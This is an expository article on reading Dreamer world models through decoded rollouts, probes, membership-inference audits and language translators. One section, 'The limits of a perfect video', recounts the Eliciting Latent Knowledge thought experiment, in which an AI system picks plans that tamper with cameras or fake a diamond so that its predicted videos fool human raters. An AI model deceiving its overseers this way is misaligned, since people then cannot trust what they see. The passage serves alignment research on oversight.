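# Reading Dreamer world models: decoded frames, probes and the limits of pixel reconstruction

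## How Dreamer stores the world, and two ways to read it

Dreamer is a family of reinforcement-learning agents that learn a model of their environment and then train their behaviour inside that model. In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to increase the total reward. Learning from real experience alone takes a great many attempts, which is slow in a video game and can be expensive or unsafe with a robot. One way around this is a world model, a learned network that predicts how an environment will change as the agent acts. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes it as an internal simulator in which the agent can rehearse courses of action, and which can serve a new task when the goal is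 changed.

Danijar Hafner and co-workers have built several versions of Dreamer. The first handled only continuous control, such as moving simulated limbs. DreamerV2, described in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020), reached human-level performance on a benchmark of 55 Atari games. DreamerV3, described in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), covered more than 150 tasks with one fixed configuration and collected diamonds in *Minecraft* without human demonstrations. Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap), still trains in imagination but has a different architecture and objective, so the equations below describe the earlier versions.

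Dreamer's world model compresses what the agent has observed into a latent state and predicts in that compressed form, so it doesn't need to produce images to make predictions. The latent state is a long list of unlabelled numbers. Researchers can turn it back into an image or train a small network to extract a known quantity from it. How far they can trust either reading depends on how the model produces the numbers.

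### The recurrent state-space model

The world model in versions 1 to 3 is a recurrent state-space model (RSSM). Its latent state at time step $t$ is a pair of vectors, a recurrent part $h_t$ and a sampled part $z_t$. Hafner and colleagues write the DreamerV3 model as six networks, with $\phi$ standing for all their weights together. The sequence model carries the state forward:

$$h_t = f_\phi(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

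It combines the previous latent state with the previous action $a_{t-1}$, and involves no randomness. The current image plays no part, so $h_t$ is a memory of everything up to the present frame but not including it. The encoder then brings in the current image $x_t$:

$$z_t \sim q_\phi(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$$

The tilde means that the network outputs a probability distribution and that the program draws $z_t$ from it. This distribution is the posterior. Since DreamerV2, $z_t$ has been a row of categorical variables, each of which takes one of a fixed number of classes, like a row of dials. DreamerV1 used Gaussian variables. The dynamics predictor does the encoder's job without the image:

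$$\hat{z}_t \sim p_\phi(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t)$$

Its output is the prior. Suppose an agent in a maze turns a corner. The recurrent part already includes the turn, but the view beyond the corner is still unknown, so a good prior spreads its probability over several kinds of corridor. Once the frame arrives, the posterior can concentrate on one. If the program feeds samples from the prior back into the sequence model at each step, the world model runs forward without new images. The resulting sequence of latent states is called an imagined rollout.

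The remaining networks all take the full latent state as input. The decoder outputs an image, the reward predictor outputs the reward, and the continue predictor outputs the probability that the episode goes on, where $c_t$ is 1 if it does and 0 if it ends:

$$\hat{x}_t \sim p_\phi(\hat{x}_t \mid h_t, z_t)$$

$$\hat{r}_t \sim p_\phi(\hat{r}_t \mid h_t, z_t)$$

$$\hat{c}_t \sim p_\phi(\hat{c}_t \mid h_t, z_t)$$

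*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) correctly describes the architecture as separating deterministic memory from stochastic uncertainty, but a trained model may not store each fact in the expected part. In *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, Vakalis (2026) trained a DreamerV3-style RSSM on synthetic images that mixed a few slowly changing coordinates with a much more conspicuous distractor, and added an output network to predict the coordinates. When this network could read both parts of the state, it got the coordinates through $h$, while $z$ still carried the distractor. The coordinates appeared in $z$ only when Vakalis restricted the network to $z$, and they became easier to recover there as the weight on the prediction task increased. In a partially observed environment, a cue that appeared early in an episode and then vanished stayed in the recurrent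 state, fading as the delay grew. Someone who inspects only $z$ may therefore conclude that the model has lost information that $h$ still holds.

### What training rewards

DreamerV3 trains all these networks together, on sequences from a store of past experience. The total loss is a weighted sum over time steps:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathrm{E}_{q_\phi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(1 \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + 1 \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1 \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}\big)\Big]$$

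The prediction loss penalises wrong images, rewards and continuation flags:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = -\log p_\phi(x_t \mid z_t, h_t) - \log p_\phi(r_t \mid z_t, h_t) - \log p_\phi(c_t \mid z_t, h_t)$$

Its image term is the reconstruction loss. DreamerV2's decoder outputs the mean of a Gaussian with unit variance, so this term is half the sum of the squared differences between real and decoded pixels, plus a constant.

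The other two losses both use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between posterior and prior, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, which is zero when they coincide:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \max\big(1, \mathrm{KL}[\,\mathrm{sg}(q_\phi(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)) \,\|\, p_\phi(z_t \mid h_t)\,]\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = \max\big(1, \mathrm{KL}[\,q_\phi(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \,\|\, \mathrm{sg}(p_\phi(z_t \mid h_t))\,]\big)$$

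The stop-gradient operator, sg, makes the training program treat whatever is inside it as a constant. The dynamics loss holds the posterior fixed and moves the prior towards it, which improves the model's predictions. In the representation loss, the prior is fixed and the posterior moves towards it, so the codes become easier to predict. The tenfold difference in weight matters because the prior is poor early in training, and pulling the codes strongly towards it would needlessly discard information.

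The "max(1, ...)" is the free-bits threshold. Below 1 nat, about 1.44 bits, each of these losses is constant and produces no gradient, so training relies on the prediction loss. Hafner and colleagues wanted a single setting that works for very different images. Complex scenes contain a lot of detail that is irrelevant to control, so they need strong pressure to simplify. In a game with plain graphics, a single pixel may matter, and the same pressure could erase it. They report that combining free bits with a small representation weight resolves this conflict.

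Dreamer's world model is trained to reconstruct pixels, even though its job is to support decisions, because the KL terms alone have a trivial solution. If the encoder gave every image the same code, the prior could match it perfectly and the model would contain no information about the world. Rewards could rule that out in principle, but they are often sparse. The *Minecraft* task has 12 milestone rewards, apart from tiny ones for health, in episodes of up to 36,000 steps, while a 64 by 64 colour image provides 12,288 target values at every step. Dreamer relies heavily on this image signal, and blocking the image gradients lowered DreamerV2's score on 51 of the 55 Atari games.

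Squared error gives every pixel equal weight, so a small object contributes little to the loss even if it matters to the game. DreamerV2 scored 41,860 at Video Pinball, against 466,895 for Rainbow, an agent with no world model. Hafner and colleagues hypothesised that the reconstruction loss gave DreamerV2's world model little reason to represent the ball, which occupies a single pixel. But DreamerV3 also reconstructs its images, and it scored 940,631 at the same game, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), the earlier version of the DreamerV3 paper. That score casts doubt on the hypothesis but doesn't rule it out, because so much else changed between the two agents, including model size.

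### Behaviour without pictures

Two further networks learn what to do. The actor outputs a distribution over actions, and the critic estimates the return, the discounted sum of future rewards. Both take the latent state $(h_t, z_t)$ as their input. Training starts from latent states that belong to replayed experience. From there the world model and the actor together produce an imagined rollout with a horizon of 16 steps, with predicted rewards along the way, and the critic's estimate $v_t$ stands in for everything beyond the horizon:

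$$R^\lambda_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\big((1-\lambda)v_t + \lambda R^\lambda_{t+1}\big), \qquad R^\lambda_T = v_T$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.997, and $\lambda = 0.95$ sets how much weight goes to longer stretches of predicted reward. The critic learns to predict these returns, and the actor learns to make an action more likely when the action's return exceeds the critic's estimate. The critic also trains on replayed sequences, at a lower weight, but its input is still latent states.

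The decoder shapes the latent state while the world model trains, but the actor and critic don't use it. Learning without decoded frames makes the method computationally practical. DreamerV2 could simulate 2,500 latent sequences in parallel on a single graphics processor, and in a full Atari run its policy learned from 468 billion imagined states, roughly 10,000 times the number of real inputs.

Dreamer does not plan ahead when it acts. At each step, the encoder computes $z_t$ from the current image, and the program samples an action from the actor. *VIGOR* (2026) notes that a disturbance in the image can change the current action through $z_t$ and then persist, because $z_t$ feeds the next recurrent state. Since the deployed agent computes no plan, a film decoded from an imagined rollout shows what the world model predicts for a given sequence of actions, not what the agent plans to do.

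### How much fits in z

DreamerV2 makes the degree of compression easy to calculate. Its $z$ consists of 32 categorical variables with 32 classes each. Choosing one class out of 32 takes 5 bits, so one sample of $z$ holds at most 160 bits. A 64 by 64 colour image has 12,288 values, or 98,304 bits at 8 bits per value, about 614 times as much. (For Atari, DreamerV2 actually used greyscale frames of 4,096 values, which brings the ratio down to about 205.)

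$z$ cannot store an arbitrary picture, so training determines what it keeps. Most of each frame may still be recoverable, because frames from one game are far from arbitrary and the decoder's weights can hold a background that never changes. The recurrent state $h$ also adds a lot of information. In DreamerV2 it has 600 continuous values and accumulates what earlier samples of $z$ contained. Images reach $h$ only through those samples, so after 50 steps, the length of a DreamerV2 training sequence, the latent state could in principle draw on up to 8,000 bits about what the agent has observed.

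Small objects need few bits. The position of a ball on a 64 by 64 grid takes 12 bits, and $z$ has room for 13 such positions. If a ball is missing from the latent state, the training losses are a more likely cause than lack of space.

The 160-bit limit applies to the sampled $z$, which the decoder and the actor receive. Some researchers instead feed their probes the class probabilities, which are 1,024 continuous numbers. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) did this with DreamerV3 in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, joining the probabilities to 512 numbers from $h$. A probe on the probabilities may pick up gradations that sampling would have removed.

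### Decoding

One reason to read these states is AI safety. People can check the text a language model writes, but an agent like Dreamer produces button presses or joint torques. Anyone relying on it would want to know, before it moves, what it predicts and whether its state represents the obstacle in front of it. The reward is a bad guide to this. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found agents that earned high rewards even though their latent predictions went wrong within a few steps. Readings can also mislead. *Recovered or Memorized?* (2026), a study of a different world model, TD-MPC2, lists transparency and alignment among the benefits of such insight and false confidence among its risks.

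Decoding means passing a latent state through a decoder and looking at the resulting image. Dreamer's world model already includes a decoder, so there is no need to train one separately. If $z$ comes from the posterior, the image shows how much of a frame survived compression. If $z$ comes from the prior, the image shows a prediction, and decoding a whole imagined rollout produces a video.

Other world models are reconstruction-free, meaning they train with no reconstruction loss and have no decoder of their own. Researchers can still train a post-hoc decoder only for inspection, without letting its gradients change the world model. In *LeWorldModel* (2026), a decoder trained this way recovers the visual scene. Its decoded rollouts of a robot arm keep the overall layout but do not fully preserve finer details, such as the angle of the gripper end.

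A decoded image mixes what the latent state contains with what the decoder has learned about typical frames. A crisp wall may come from the decoder's weights alone, and an object missing from the image may still be represented in the latent state. A decoder minimizes squared error by drawing the average of the possible frames. If the latent state leaves a ball equally likely to be in any of 20 places, the best image shows each place at a twentieth of the ball's brightness over the background, which is too faint to see. Even when the state does fix the ball's position, the decoder may not have learned to draw a one-pixel ball, because doing so barely reduces its error.

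### Probing

A probe is a small network that learns to predict a known quantity, such as an object's position, directly from a world model's latent states, without decoding them into images. The world model is frozen, meaning its weights no longer change. The researcher runs it on recorded episodes, pairs each latent state with the true value from the simulator, fits the probe on some of the pairs and tests it on the rest. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so splitting the frames at random would put near-copies of the training data into the test set. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore split by whole episodes, using 80% for fitting and 20% for testing.

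A linear probe is a single affine map, a weighted sum of the latent numbers plus a constant. A nonlinear probe has one or more hidden layers. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026), a study of transformers, uses one hidden layer of 128 units, and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used two, of 128 and 64 units. If a linear probe succeeds, the state contains the quantity in a very accessible form. If only a nonlinear probe succeeds, the information is still there, but the probe had to do some of the computation needed to extract it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed the difference by passing the true state of a simulated cart and pole through an invertible scrambling, which loses no information. Linear recovery became poor, while nonlinear recovery stayed perfect.

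The scores in such studies are mostly variants of two measures. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of $(y - \hat{y})^2$, where $y$ is the true value and $\hat{y}$ the probe's output. $R^2$ compares the squared error with that of always answering the mean $\bar{y}$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that does no better than predicting the mean scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Because the denominator is the spread of the test data, the same error in centimetres gives a higher $R^2$ for an object that moves widely than for one that barely moves. Some papers report the correlation $r$ instead, which does not penalise errors of scale. If a quantity averages zero and the probe always outputs twice the true value, $r$ is 1 and $R^2$ is 0.

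A probe's score also needs a baseline. In a shuffled control, the researcher breaks the link between inputs and labels and trains the same kind of probe again, to measure how well it does with nothing to learn. A second control applies the probe to an untrained network of the same architecture. This baseline is usually harder to beat, because random weights preserve most of the information in an image, and a capable probe may still recover an object's position. If a probe does equally well on the trained and untrained networks, it has found information that was already in the image rather than anything training added. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used a shuffled control but no untrained network, so their probe scores can't be used to distinguish what training added from what was already in the image. Vakalis compared against shuffled targets and also against a model trained on reconstruction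 only, which isolates the effect of the extra training signal.

A null probe result is harder to interpret than a positive one. In one of Vakalis's experiments, an RSSM could have inferred a hidden parameter from how the observations responded to actions over time. A linear probe for that signal scored slightly below zero at every setting. Yet the same signal improved the model's own predictions by about 0.015 nats per token, so the model was using some information that the probe missed. A null result may mean only that the probe did not work, and a positive control helps check for this. In another experiment where the probes found nothing, Vakalis ran further probes on the same states for a quantity that was certainly there, and these scored between 0.85 and 1.0.

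## Dreamer's imagined futures shown as video

Researchers usually demonstrate a Dreamer world model by decoding one of its imagined rollouts and showing the frames beside the real ones. For DreamerV3, Hafner and colleagues did this with a maze from the DMLab suite of 3D environments and with a four-legged robot. The model received 5 images and the full sequence of actions, then predicted the next 45 frames without seeing another image. The researchers concluded that the model learns the underlying structure of each environment.

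### From 5 images to 45 predicted frames

The procedure starts from a recorded episode. For each of the first five steps, the encoder reads the image, the program samples $z_t$ from the posterior, and the decoder reconstructs the image from $(h_t, z_t)$. Steps 6 to 50 are an imagined rollout, which uses the recorded actions but not the images. At each of these steps, the program samples $\hat{z}_t$ from the prior, and the decoder produces a frame from $(h_t, \hat{z}_t)$. The program never feeds decoded frames back into the model, so a decoding error in one frame does not affect the next.

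Researchers call such a prediction open-loop because no new observation corrects it. The actions come from the recording so that the real and predicted frames follow from the same behaviour.

The format goes back to PlaNet, the planning agent for which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues designed the RSSM (*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, 2018). They also showed five reconstructed frames followed by open-loop predictions, with action sequences picked at random from test episodes. They reported pixel-accurate predictions for 50 steps in a task with a simulated running cheetah. Those 50 steps cover 200 simulator steps, because PlaNet repeated each of the cheetah's actions four times. PlaNet's planner looked only 12 steps ahead, and DreamerV3's actor trains on 16 imagined steps, compared with the 45 predicted frames in its videos. Both sets of videos therefore require the model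 to predict further ahead than the agent itself needs.

The maze and the robot test different things. The robot's body is in view from the start, so most of what follows depends on its pose and the actions. Five frames of a maze show only a short stretch of corridor. If the recorded agent then turns into an unseen part, the model has no information about what is there unless it learned that maze during training. The dynamics are therefore at fault if the view swings left when the action turns right, but not if a wall beyond the corner is the wrong colour.

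### What a viewer can catch

Reading a Dreamer model this way requires no labels, no extra training and no decision beforehand about what to look for. Someone who has never heard of a latent state can see in a video that the walls dissolve after 20 steps, which a probe for a ball's position would never show. Limbs that sink through the floor, objects that vanish and scenes that don't respond to the actions are also easy to spot. The method works on a real robot too, where no simulator can supply the true positions needed to train a probe.

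Researchers still judge imagined futures by eye. *Dream to Remember* (2026) compares imagined and recorded trajectories from a DreamerV2 model, on a robot benchmark called CALVIN and on a physical robot, and finds that the imagined ones follow the progress of the task closely. It also rates DreamerV2, by eye, as more faithful than another world model, A2World. But A2World was imagining unseen tasks from a different benchmark, so the tasks may account for the difference. A handful of clips can reveal a gross failure but can't show how often it happens.

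### Where the frame and the latent state part

During training, the decoder receives only latent states whose $z$ comes from the posterior, but in an imagined rollout $z$ comes from the prior. This difference matters if the prior's samples don't look like codes the encoder would have produced, and nothing guarantees that they will. The free-bits threshold removes the penalty on any divergence below 1 nat, and the KL terms train the prior to predict only one step ahead, while the video chains 45 predictions. In the PlaNet paper, Hafner and colleagues discussed observation overshooting, a remedy that also decodes the multi-step predictions during training and penalises their errors, but they considered it too computationally demanding for images.

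So if frame 40 looks wrong, either the latent state has drifted away from the truth or the decoder has met a combination of $h$ and $z$ that it never learned to draw. A researcher can partly separate these by running the encoder on all 50 real images as well, which gives a reconstruction $\hat{x}^{\text{rec}}_t$ to set beside the open-loop frame $\hat{x}^{\text{open}}_t$:

$$x_t - \hat{x}^{\text{open}}_t = \big(x_t - \hat{x}^{\text{rec}}_t\big) + \big(\hat{x}^{\text{rec}}_t - \hat{x}^{\text{open}}_t\big)$$

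The first bracket is what compression and decoding lost even when the model had the image, and the second is what changed because the model didn't have it. If a ball is missing from both decoded frames, its absence isn't evidence that the dynamics are wrong. Latent rollout consistency (LRC) leaves out the decoder and measures how well an imagined rollout matches the latent states inferred from the images that actually followed.

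Blur is a less reliable sign of uncertainty than it looks. The decoder averages over whatever the latent state leaves unspecified, which produces blur, but the model also samples one $\hat{z}_t$ at each step. If the prior gives a door an even chance of being open or shut, a single rollout will show one or the other, and the image may be quite sharp. A viewer can't tell from one clip whether the prior made that outcome certain or gave it a probability of one half. This uncertainty is easy to measure by running the model many times from the same start with the same actions and seeing how far the rollouts spread.

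Detail that comes from the decoder's own weights is much harder to isolate. The useful test is to change the environment so that it no longer matches what the model has learned. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) adds a measure of uncertainty about imagined states to DreamerV3 and three other world models. In a maze with two altered rooms, this measure flagged both, while the unmodified DreamerV3 flagged neither. On the cheetah task, the uncertainty fell during learning along with the model's error. Showing such a measure alongside a video would be valuable, since the frames of a bad rollout can look as convincing as those of a good one. However, it would not show which parts of a frame the weights have filled in.

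*Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* notes that two other world models, Δ-IRIS and DIAMOND, require the agent to train directly from pixels, so the generated frame is the policy's input. Dreamer's actor instead takes the latent state $(h_t, z_t)$ as input, so a blur in the decoded frame may not affect its actions, and it may ignore an object that the decoder draws perfectly. Finding out which details affect the actor requires altering the latent state and recording whether the actions change, because the video alone can't show this.

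The reward predictor also reads the latent state, but its errors don't appear in the decoded frames. In *When the World Model Lies*, Khassanov (2026) trained DreamerV3 on AntMaze, a navigation task with very sparse rewards, and found that after 500,000 steps the imagined reward was about 50 times the real one. The ratio is inflated because the real reward was close to zero, but an agent that trains on imagined rewards will still learn the wrong thing. The model already outputs a predicted reward at every step, so a researcher can simply print it next to the frame.

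All these videos replay recorded actions. When the actions come from a policy other than the one that collected the training data, further failures appear, including a ball that disappears in Pong. A rollout can show what a particular agent would do only if it includes that agent's choices. *DreamTest* (2026) searches for situations in which a trained agent fails. It adapts the RSSM to model the agent's actions and adds an output that predicts failure, so the search does not require a person to watch the frames.

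### The limits of a perfect video

A better decoder and a better prior would close several of these gaps, but they would not help with a problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, raised in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor uses the camera images so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict the video the camera would record next. People rate such videos, another model learns to predict their ratings, and the system carries out the actions whose predicted video scores best.

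Some of these action sequences protect the diamond. Others end with a fake on the pedestal or a tampered camera, but their predicted videos look just as good. Those videos are correct in every pixel, because they predict what the camera will record. The predictor must still represent the tampering internally, even though the video doesn't show it, or it could not have predicted what the camera would record afterwards. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them, since a capable enough system might find plans that fool them all.

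A decoded Dreamer frame can omit anything outside the camera's view, however well the model represents it. In PlaNet's cartpole task, for example, the camera is fixed and the cart can roll out of sight. Even a perfect decoder would then produce a frame without the cart, but the agent has to remember where the cart went to swing the pole up. PlaNet scored 821, against 850 for a planner that used the true simulator, so its latent state probably kept track of the cart well enough, although the score doesn't measure how often the cart left the frame.

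The more alarming part of the argument, about tampering, applies to Dreamer only under certain conditions. In the vault example, the system searches for videos that people like, and this search favours tampering. Dreamer's actor maximises predicted reward, and nothing pushes it towards rollouts that look good when decoded. That would change if people approved or rejected policies by watching decoded rollouts, or if their ratings of these videos became the reward.

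Christiano and colleagues instead want a reporter, an additional output network that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions. They consider training it on situations simple enough for people to label with confidence, but this could produce either of two reporters that fit the labels equally well. The direct translator converts what the predictor represents into an answer. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video, so it repeats the person's mistake whenever the video is misleading. The Alignment Research Center was still working on this problem in a follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which aims to distinguish predictions in which the diamond stays from those in which it only appears to.

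A probe on Dreamer's latent states is a small version of the reporter in the vault example. In simulation, it has an advantage over that reporter because its labels come from the simulator, which records the cart's position even when the camera can't see it. If the training episodes include such moments, a probe that reproduces what a viewer would believe gets them wrong, which increases its loss. A probe for a real robot doesn't have this advantage if its labels come from people who watched the camera feed.

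### Training episodes in the imagined frames

If the decoder supplies detail from its weights, some of that detail may be specific to the episodes it trained on. Ng's *Imagined Memorisation* tested this on four Atari games with a membership-inference audit of DreamerV3 and IRIS, a transformer-based world model. Such an audit checks whether an outsider can distinguish a model's training episodes from other episodes.

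Ng used three kinds of attack. The first scores how well the model's imagined frames reproduce an episode, the second uses the dynamics model's loss, and the third measures how rollouts diverge under adversarially chosen actions. Researchers usually judge such attacks by their AUC, the probability of ranking a random training episode above a random one from outside the training set, which would be 0.5 for random guessing.

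For DreamerV3, the strongest evidence came from the game *Krull*. The reconstruction attack reached an AUC of 0.682, and the adversarial-action attack also separated the two groups, with $p < 10^{-10}$. Such a small p-value means the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't measure how large the difference is. An attacker with an AUC of 0.682 would often be wrong about an individual episode.

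The reconstruction attack had its strongest results on IRIS. On *Ms. Pac-Man*, it had an AUC of 0.999 and caught 98% of the training episodes while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. At the same false-positive rate, the loss-based attack caught none on the same trained model. Across both world models, five of the eight loss-based tests did worse than guessing. One abstract gives the rollout length as 30 frames, while in the other Ng gives 45.

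Ng concludes that memorisation in such models concentrates in the decoder pathway, so a sharp and accurate rollout of a familiar episode may be partly recall. However, by Ng's own account, different policies collected the training episodes and the outside ones, so the two sets cover different parts of the games. Ng uses this difference to explain why the loss-based attack fails and holds that it leaves the pixel signal intact. But it could also help the reconstruction attack, because a decoder will draw unfamiliar screens badly whether or not it has memorised any particular episode. Testing outside episodes from the same policy would show whether memorisation explains the result. Until then, the DreamerV3 result suggests only some dependence on the training data, which is a good reason to make these videos from held-out episodes, as was done for PlaNet.

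### Rollouts translated into sentences

Latent states can be translated into text as well as decoded into images. Barker and Leonetti (2026), in *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language*, trained a translator for DreamerV3 that takes a sequence of latent states and describes in words what happens in it. They call the system Somniloquy, which means sleep talking.

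The translator is an encoder-decoder transformer, a design common in machine translation. Its training examples come from a narrator, a program the researchers wrote by hand for each environment to describe the simulator's true states in words. The narrator runs only during training and testing. It can mention things the camera doesn't show, which partly answers the objection about the vault, but the translator will never report anything the narrator wasn't written to describe.

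To test it, Barker and Leonetti let the actor choose actions inside the world model for 16 steps and translated the rollout into text. Then they took the same 16 actions in the real environment, had the narrator describe what happened, and compared the two texts. They call the rollout a plan, although DreamerV3 doesn't follow one when it acts normally. They scored the match with BLEU-4, which counts shared sequences of up to four words and runs from 0 to 1.

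In Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional relative of *Minecraft*, scores were high throughout training. In AI2THOR, a realistic 3D kitchen, they were lower and more variable during training but still good. The design made good scores easier to achieve. Each Crafter run used a single fixed world, so the model could learn its map. A hand-written narrator also tends to reuse its phrasing, so a translation that names the wrong object may still share most of its words with the correct one.

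In another experiment, the researchers used a small grid world with teleporters that send the agent to random places. They translated 30 rollouts from each starting state into words and compared each destination's frequency with its true probability. The two matched only approximately. Such a comparison needs repeated sampling because a single decoded video shows only one possible outcome, and outcomes are easy to count when they are described in words.

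Barker and Leonetti also trained a version in which the translation loss could not alter the world model, and it translated about as well. So the latent state already held what the translator needed to score well. They mention concurrent work by Wu and co-workers, who fine-tuned a vision-language model to translate the states of a frozen Dreamer.

Somniloquy attaches language to the latent state, so it can also turn a sentence into a reward. In a grid world, the researchers trained policies inside a frozen world model to reach states whose translation contained a goal, such as going to the red key. The policies reached 100% success on all four goals in the real environment within 100 policy updates, but so did policies trained with a cruder way of assigning the reward and a baseline with access to the true reward. This success is evidence that the translations were accurate, because a policy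 trained on false ones would have gone to the wrong place.

When a translation and the real outcome disagree, Barker and Leonetti can't tell whether the world model predicted wrongly or the translator misread a correct prediction. Decoded frames are ambiguous in the same way, but some decoder errors are visible as smears and artefacts. Errors are harder to spot in text because a wrong sentence reads as smoothly as a correct one.

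### Dreamer 4 and playing inside the model

In Dreamer 4, Hafner and colleagues replaced the RSSM with two transformers, arguing that earlier Dreamer models lacked the capacity for complex real-world data. The first, a tokenizer, compresses each video frame into a set of continuous numbers, and its decoder turns them back into a frame. Once the tokenizer is trained, its weights stay fixed, and the second transformer, a dynamics model, learns to predict the numbers for the next frame from earlier frames and actions. The dynamics model has no recurrent $h$ to accumulate the past. Its context is 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds of *Minecraft*, which limits its consistency over time to that span.

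Some gaps between frame and state remain in Dreamer 4. The decoder is trained on encodings of real frames but must also decode predicted ones. The policy still uses the transformer's internal output, while the decoded frames are for people to view. Two features should favour sharp images, however. The dynamics model generates each frame by refining noise in four passes, which yields one sample instead of an average, and the tokenizer's loss combines squared error with LPIPS, a measure of perceptual similarity. If the images are sharper, uncertainty will more often appear as a crisp but incorrect object, and viewers will lose blur as one of their few warning signs.

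Dreamer 4 lets a person play inside its imagined *Minecraft* video with mouse and keyboard. It produces 21 frames per second on a single processor, slightly faster than the game itself. Hafner and colleagues gave a player a starting frame and a task, such as building a wall, riding a boat, or looking away from an object and back. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks in Dreamer 4, compared with 5 in the large version of Oasis, an earlier *Minecraft* world model, and none in the small version or in Lucid-v1. The large Oasis model failed at building because it "autocompleted": after the player placed a few blocks, it generated whole structures the player had not built. Dreamer 4 had a weakness in the inventory, where items were sometimes unclear or changed over time.

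Playing tests cause and effect better than replaying a recording, because the player can try whatever seems most likely to break the model, and recorded gameplay may never include that. But the player has no real frame to compare against and has to judge each outcome from knowledge of the game, and 16 pass-or-fail tasks give only a coarse scale. Fréchet video distance, the automatic score that guided the design, compares the statistics of generated and real clips. It therefore measures whether the output looks like *Minecraft*, but not whether a particular action had the right result.

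The best evidence that Dreamer 4's imagined game resembles the real one is that practising in it made the agent better at the real game. The agent first learned to imitate recorded play, then practised only inside the model, never interacting with the real game during training. Over 1,000 episodes in the real game, it made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found diamonds in 0.7%, doing better than the same agent before the imagined practice. Skills learned from badly wrong predictions would not have carried over this well. The diamond rate is low, but earlier agents had needed to interact with the game to find any.

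Later work has built on this design. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) trains a 350-million-parameter model that largely follows Dreamer 4's recipe to study the false content such models generate. *CausalDreamer* (2026) starts from a model of the same kind and aims for disentangled latents, in which different factors of the scene occupy different parts of the representation. This would make the state easier to read without decoding it. OpenDreamer is an open reproduction of Dreamer 4. According to Noqta (2026), a technology company's blog, its developers released the whole training pipeline in July 2026, along with a browser demo that switches frame by frame between a real *Minecraft* stream and one generated by the model.

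## Reading maps and hidden objects from the latent state

Probes can also test whether a world model keeps track of what the camera no longer shows, such as the rooms behind the agent. In *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes*, Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner (2022) trained probes on DreamerV2's RSSM to recover a maze's floor plan and the positions of the objects in it. The probes got most of the floor plan right in small mazes, but in large ones they recovered the walls barely better than guessing.

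### The maze and the recordings

Memory Maze is a treasure hunt in a 3D maze that contains several coloured objects. A coloured border around the image tells the agent which object to find. Touching that object earns a reward of 1, and the game then picks another target. Walls and objects stay where they are for the whole episode, so an agent that remembers them can take the shortest path every time. Each episode has a new maze, so the network's weights can't store the layout in advance. The agent has to work out where it is from what it has seen and how it has moved, whereas in DMLab's mazes it can easily tell from the skyline.

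The smallest maze measures 9 by 9 tiles and has 3 objects in 3 or 4 rooms. The largest measures 15 by 15 and has 6 objects in 9 rooms. For each of these two sizes, Pasukonis and colleagues recorded 30,000 trajectories of 1,000 steps and set aside 1,000 of them for evaluation. A scripted policy steered the agent to randomly chosen points, with some noise in its actions. The researchers did not use a trained agent because its behaviour might have favoured some models over others. Each recording contains the images and actions, along with the floor plan, the agent's position and heading, and the location of every object.

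They trained the RSSM on these recordings, froze it and then trained a probe with four hidden layers of 1,024 units. The probe's input was the full latent state, $h$ and $z$ together, plus the agent's true position and heading. One version predicted whether each tile was a wall and was scored by the share of tiles it got right. Another predicted where each object lay relative to the agent and was scored by mean squared error.

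The researchers scored only the second half of each trajectory, because early in an episode the agent is still exploring, and a model can't remember a corridor that the camera hasn't shown yet. They reasoned that a model with perfect memory could get every tile right in the remaining steps.

### Most of a small map, little of a large one

Pasukonis and colleagues tested two ways of training the RSSM. The standard way resets the recurrent state to zero at the start of every 48-step training sequence. The alternative, truncated backpropagation through time (TBTT), starts each sequence from the final state of the previous one. During evaluation, both versions ran through all 1,000 steps without a reset, so the standard RSSM had to carry its state across about 20 times as many steps as in training.

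Several comparisons help interpret these scores. The constant guess always predicts the training average. The no-memory probe receives only a compressed code of the current image. VAE+GRU, a simpler recurrent model, learns to compress single images before it learns how they follow one another. The supervised model has the same architecture as VAE+GRU, but the probe's loss trains the whole network, so the model's score is an optimistic upper bound.

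| Input to the probe | 9×9 walls (accuracy) | 15×15 walls (accuracy) | 9×9 objects (error) | 15×15 objects (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 80.8% | 78.3% | 23.9 | 64.8 |
| Current image only | 84.1% | 78.7% | 17.2 | 56.2 |
| RSSM | 89.0% | 80.0% | 8.3 | 39.5 |
| VAE+GRU with TBTT | 90.0% | 80.2% | 7.8 | 34.9 |
| RSSM with TBTT | 94.0% | 80.5% | 6.2 | 33.8 |
| Supervised model | 99.7% | 88.5% | 0.3 | 9.2 |

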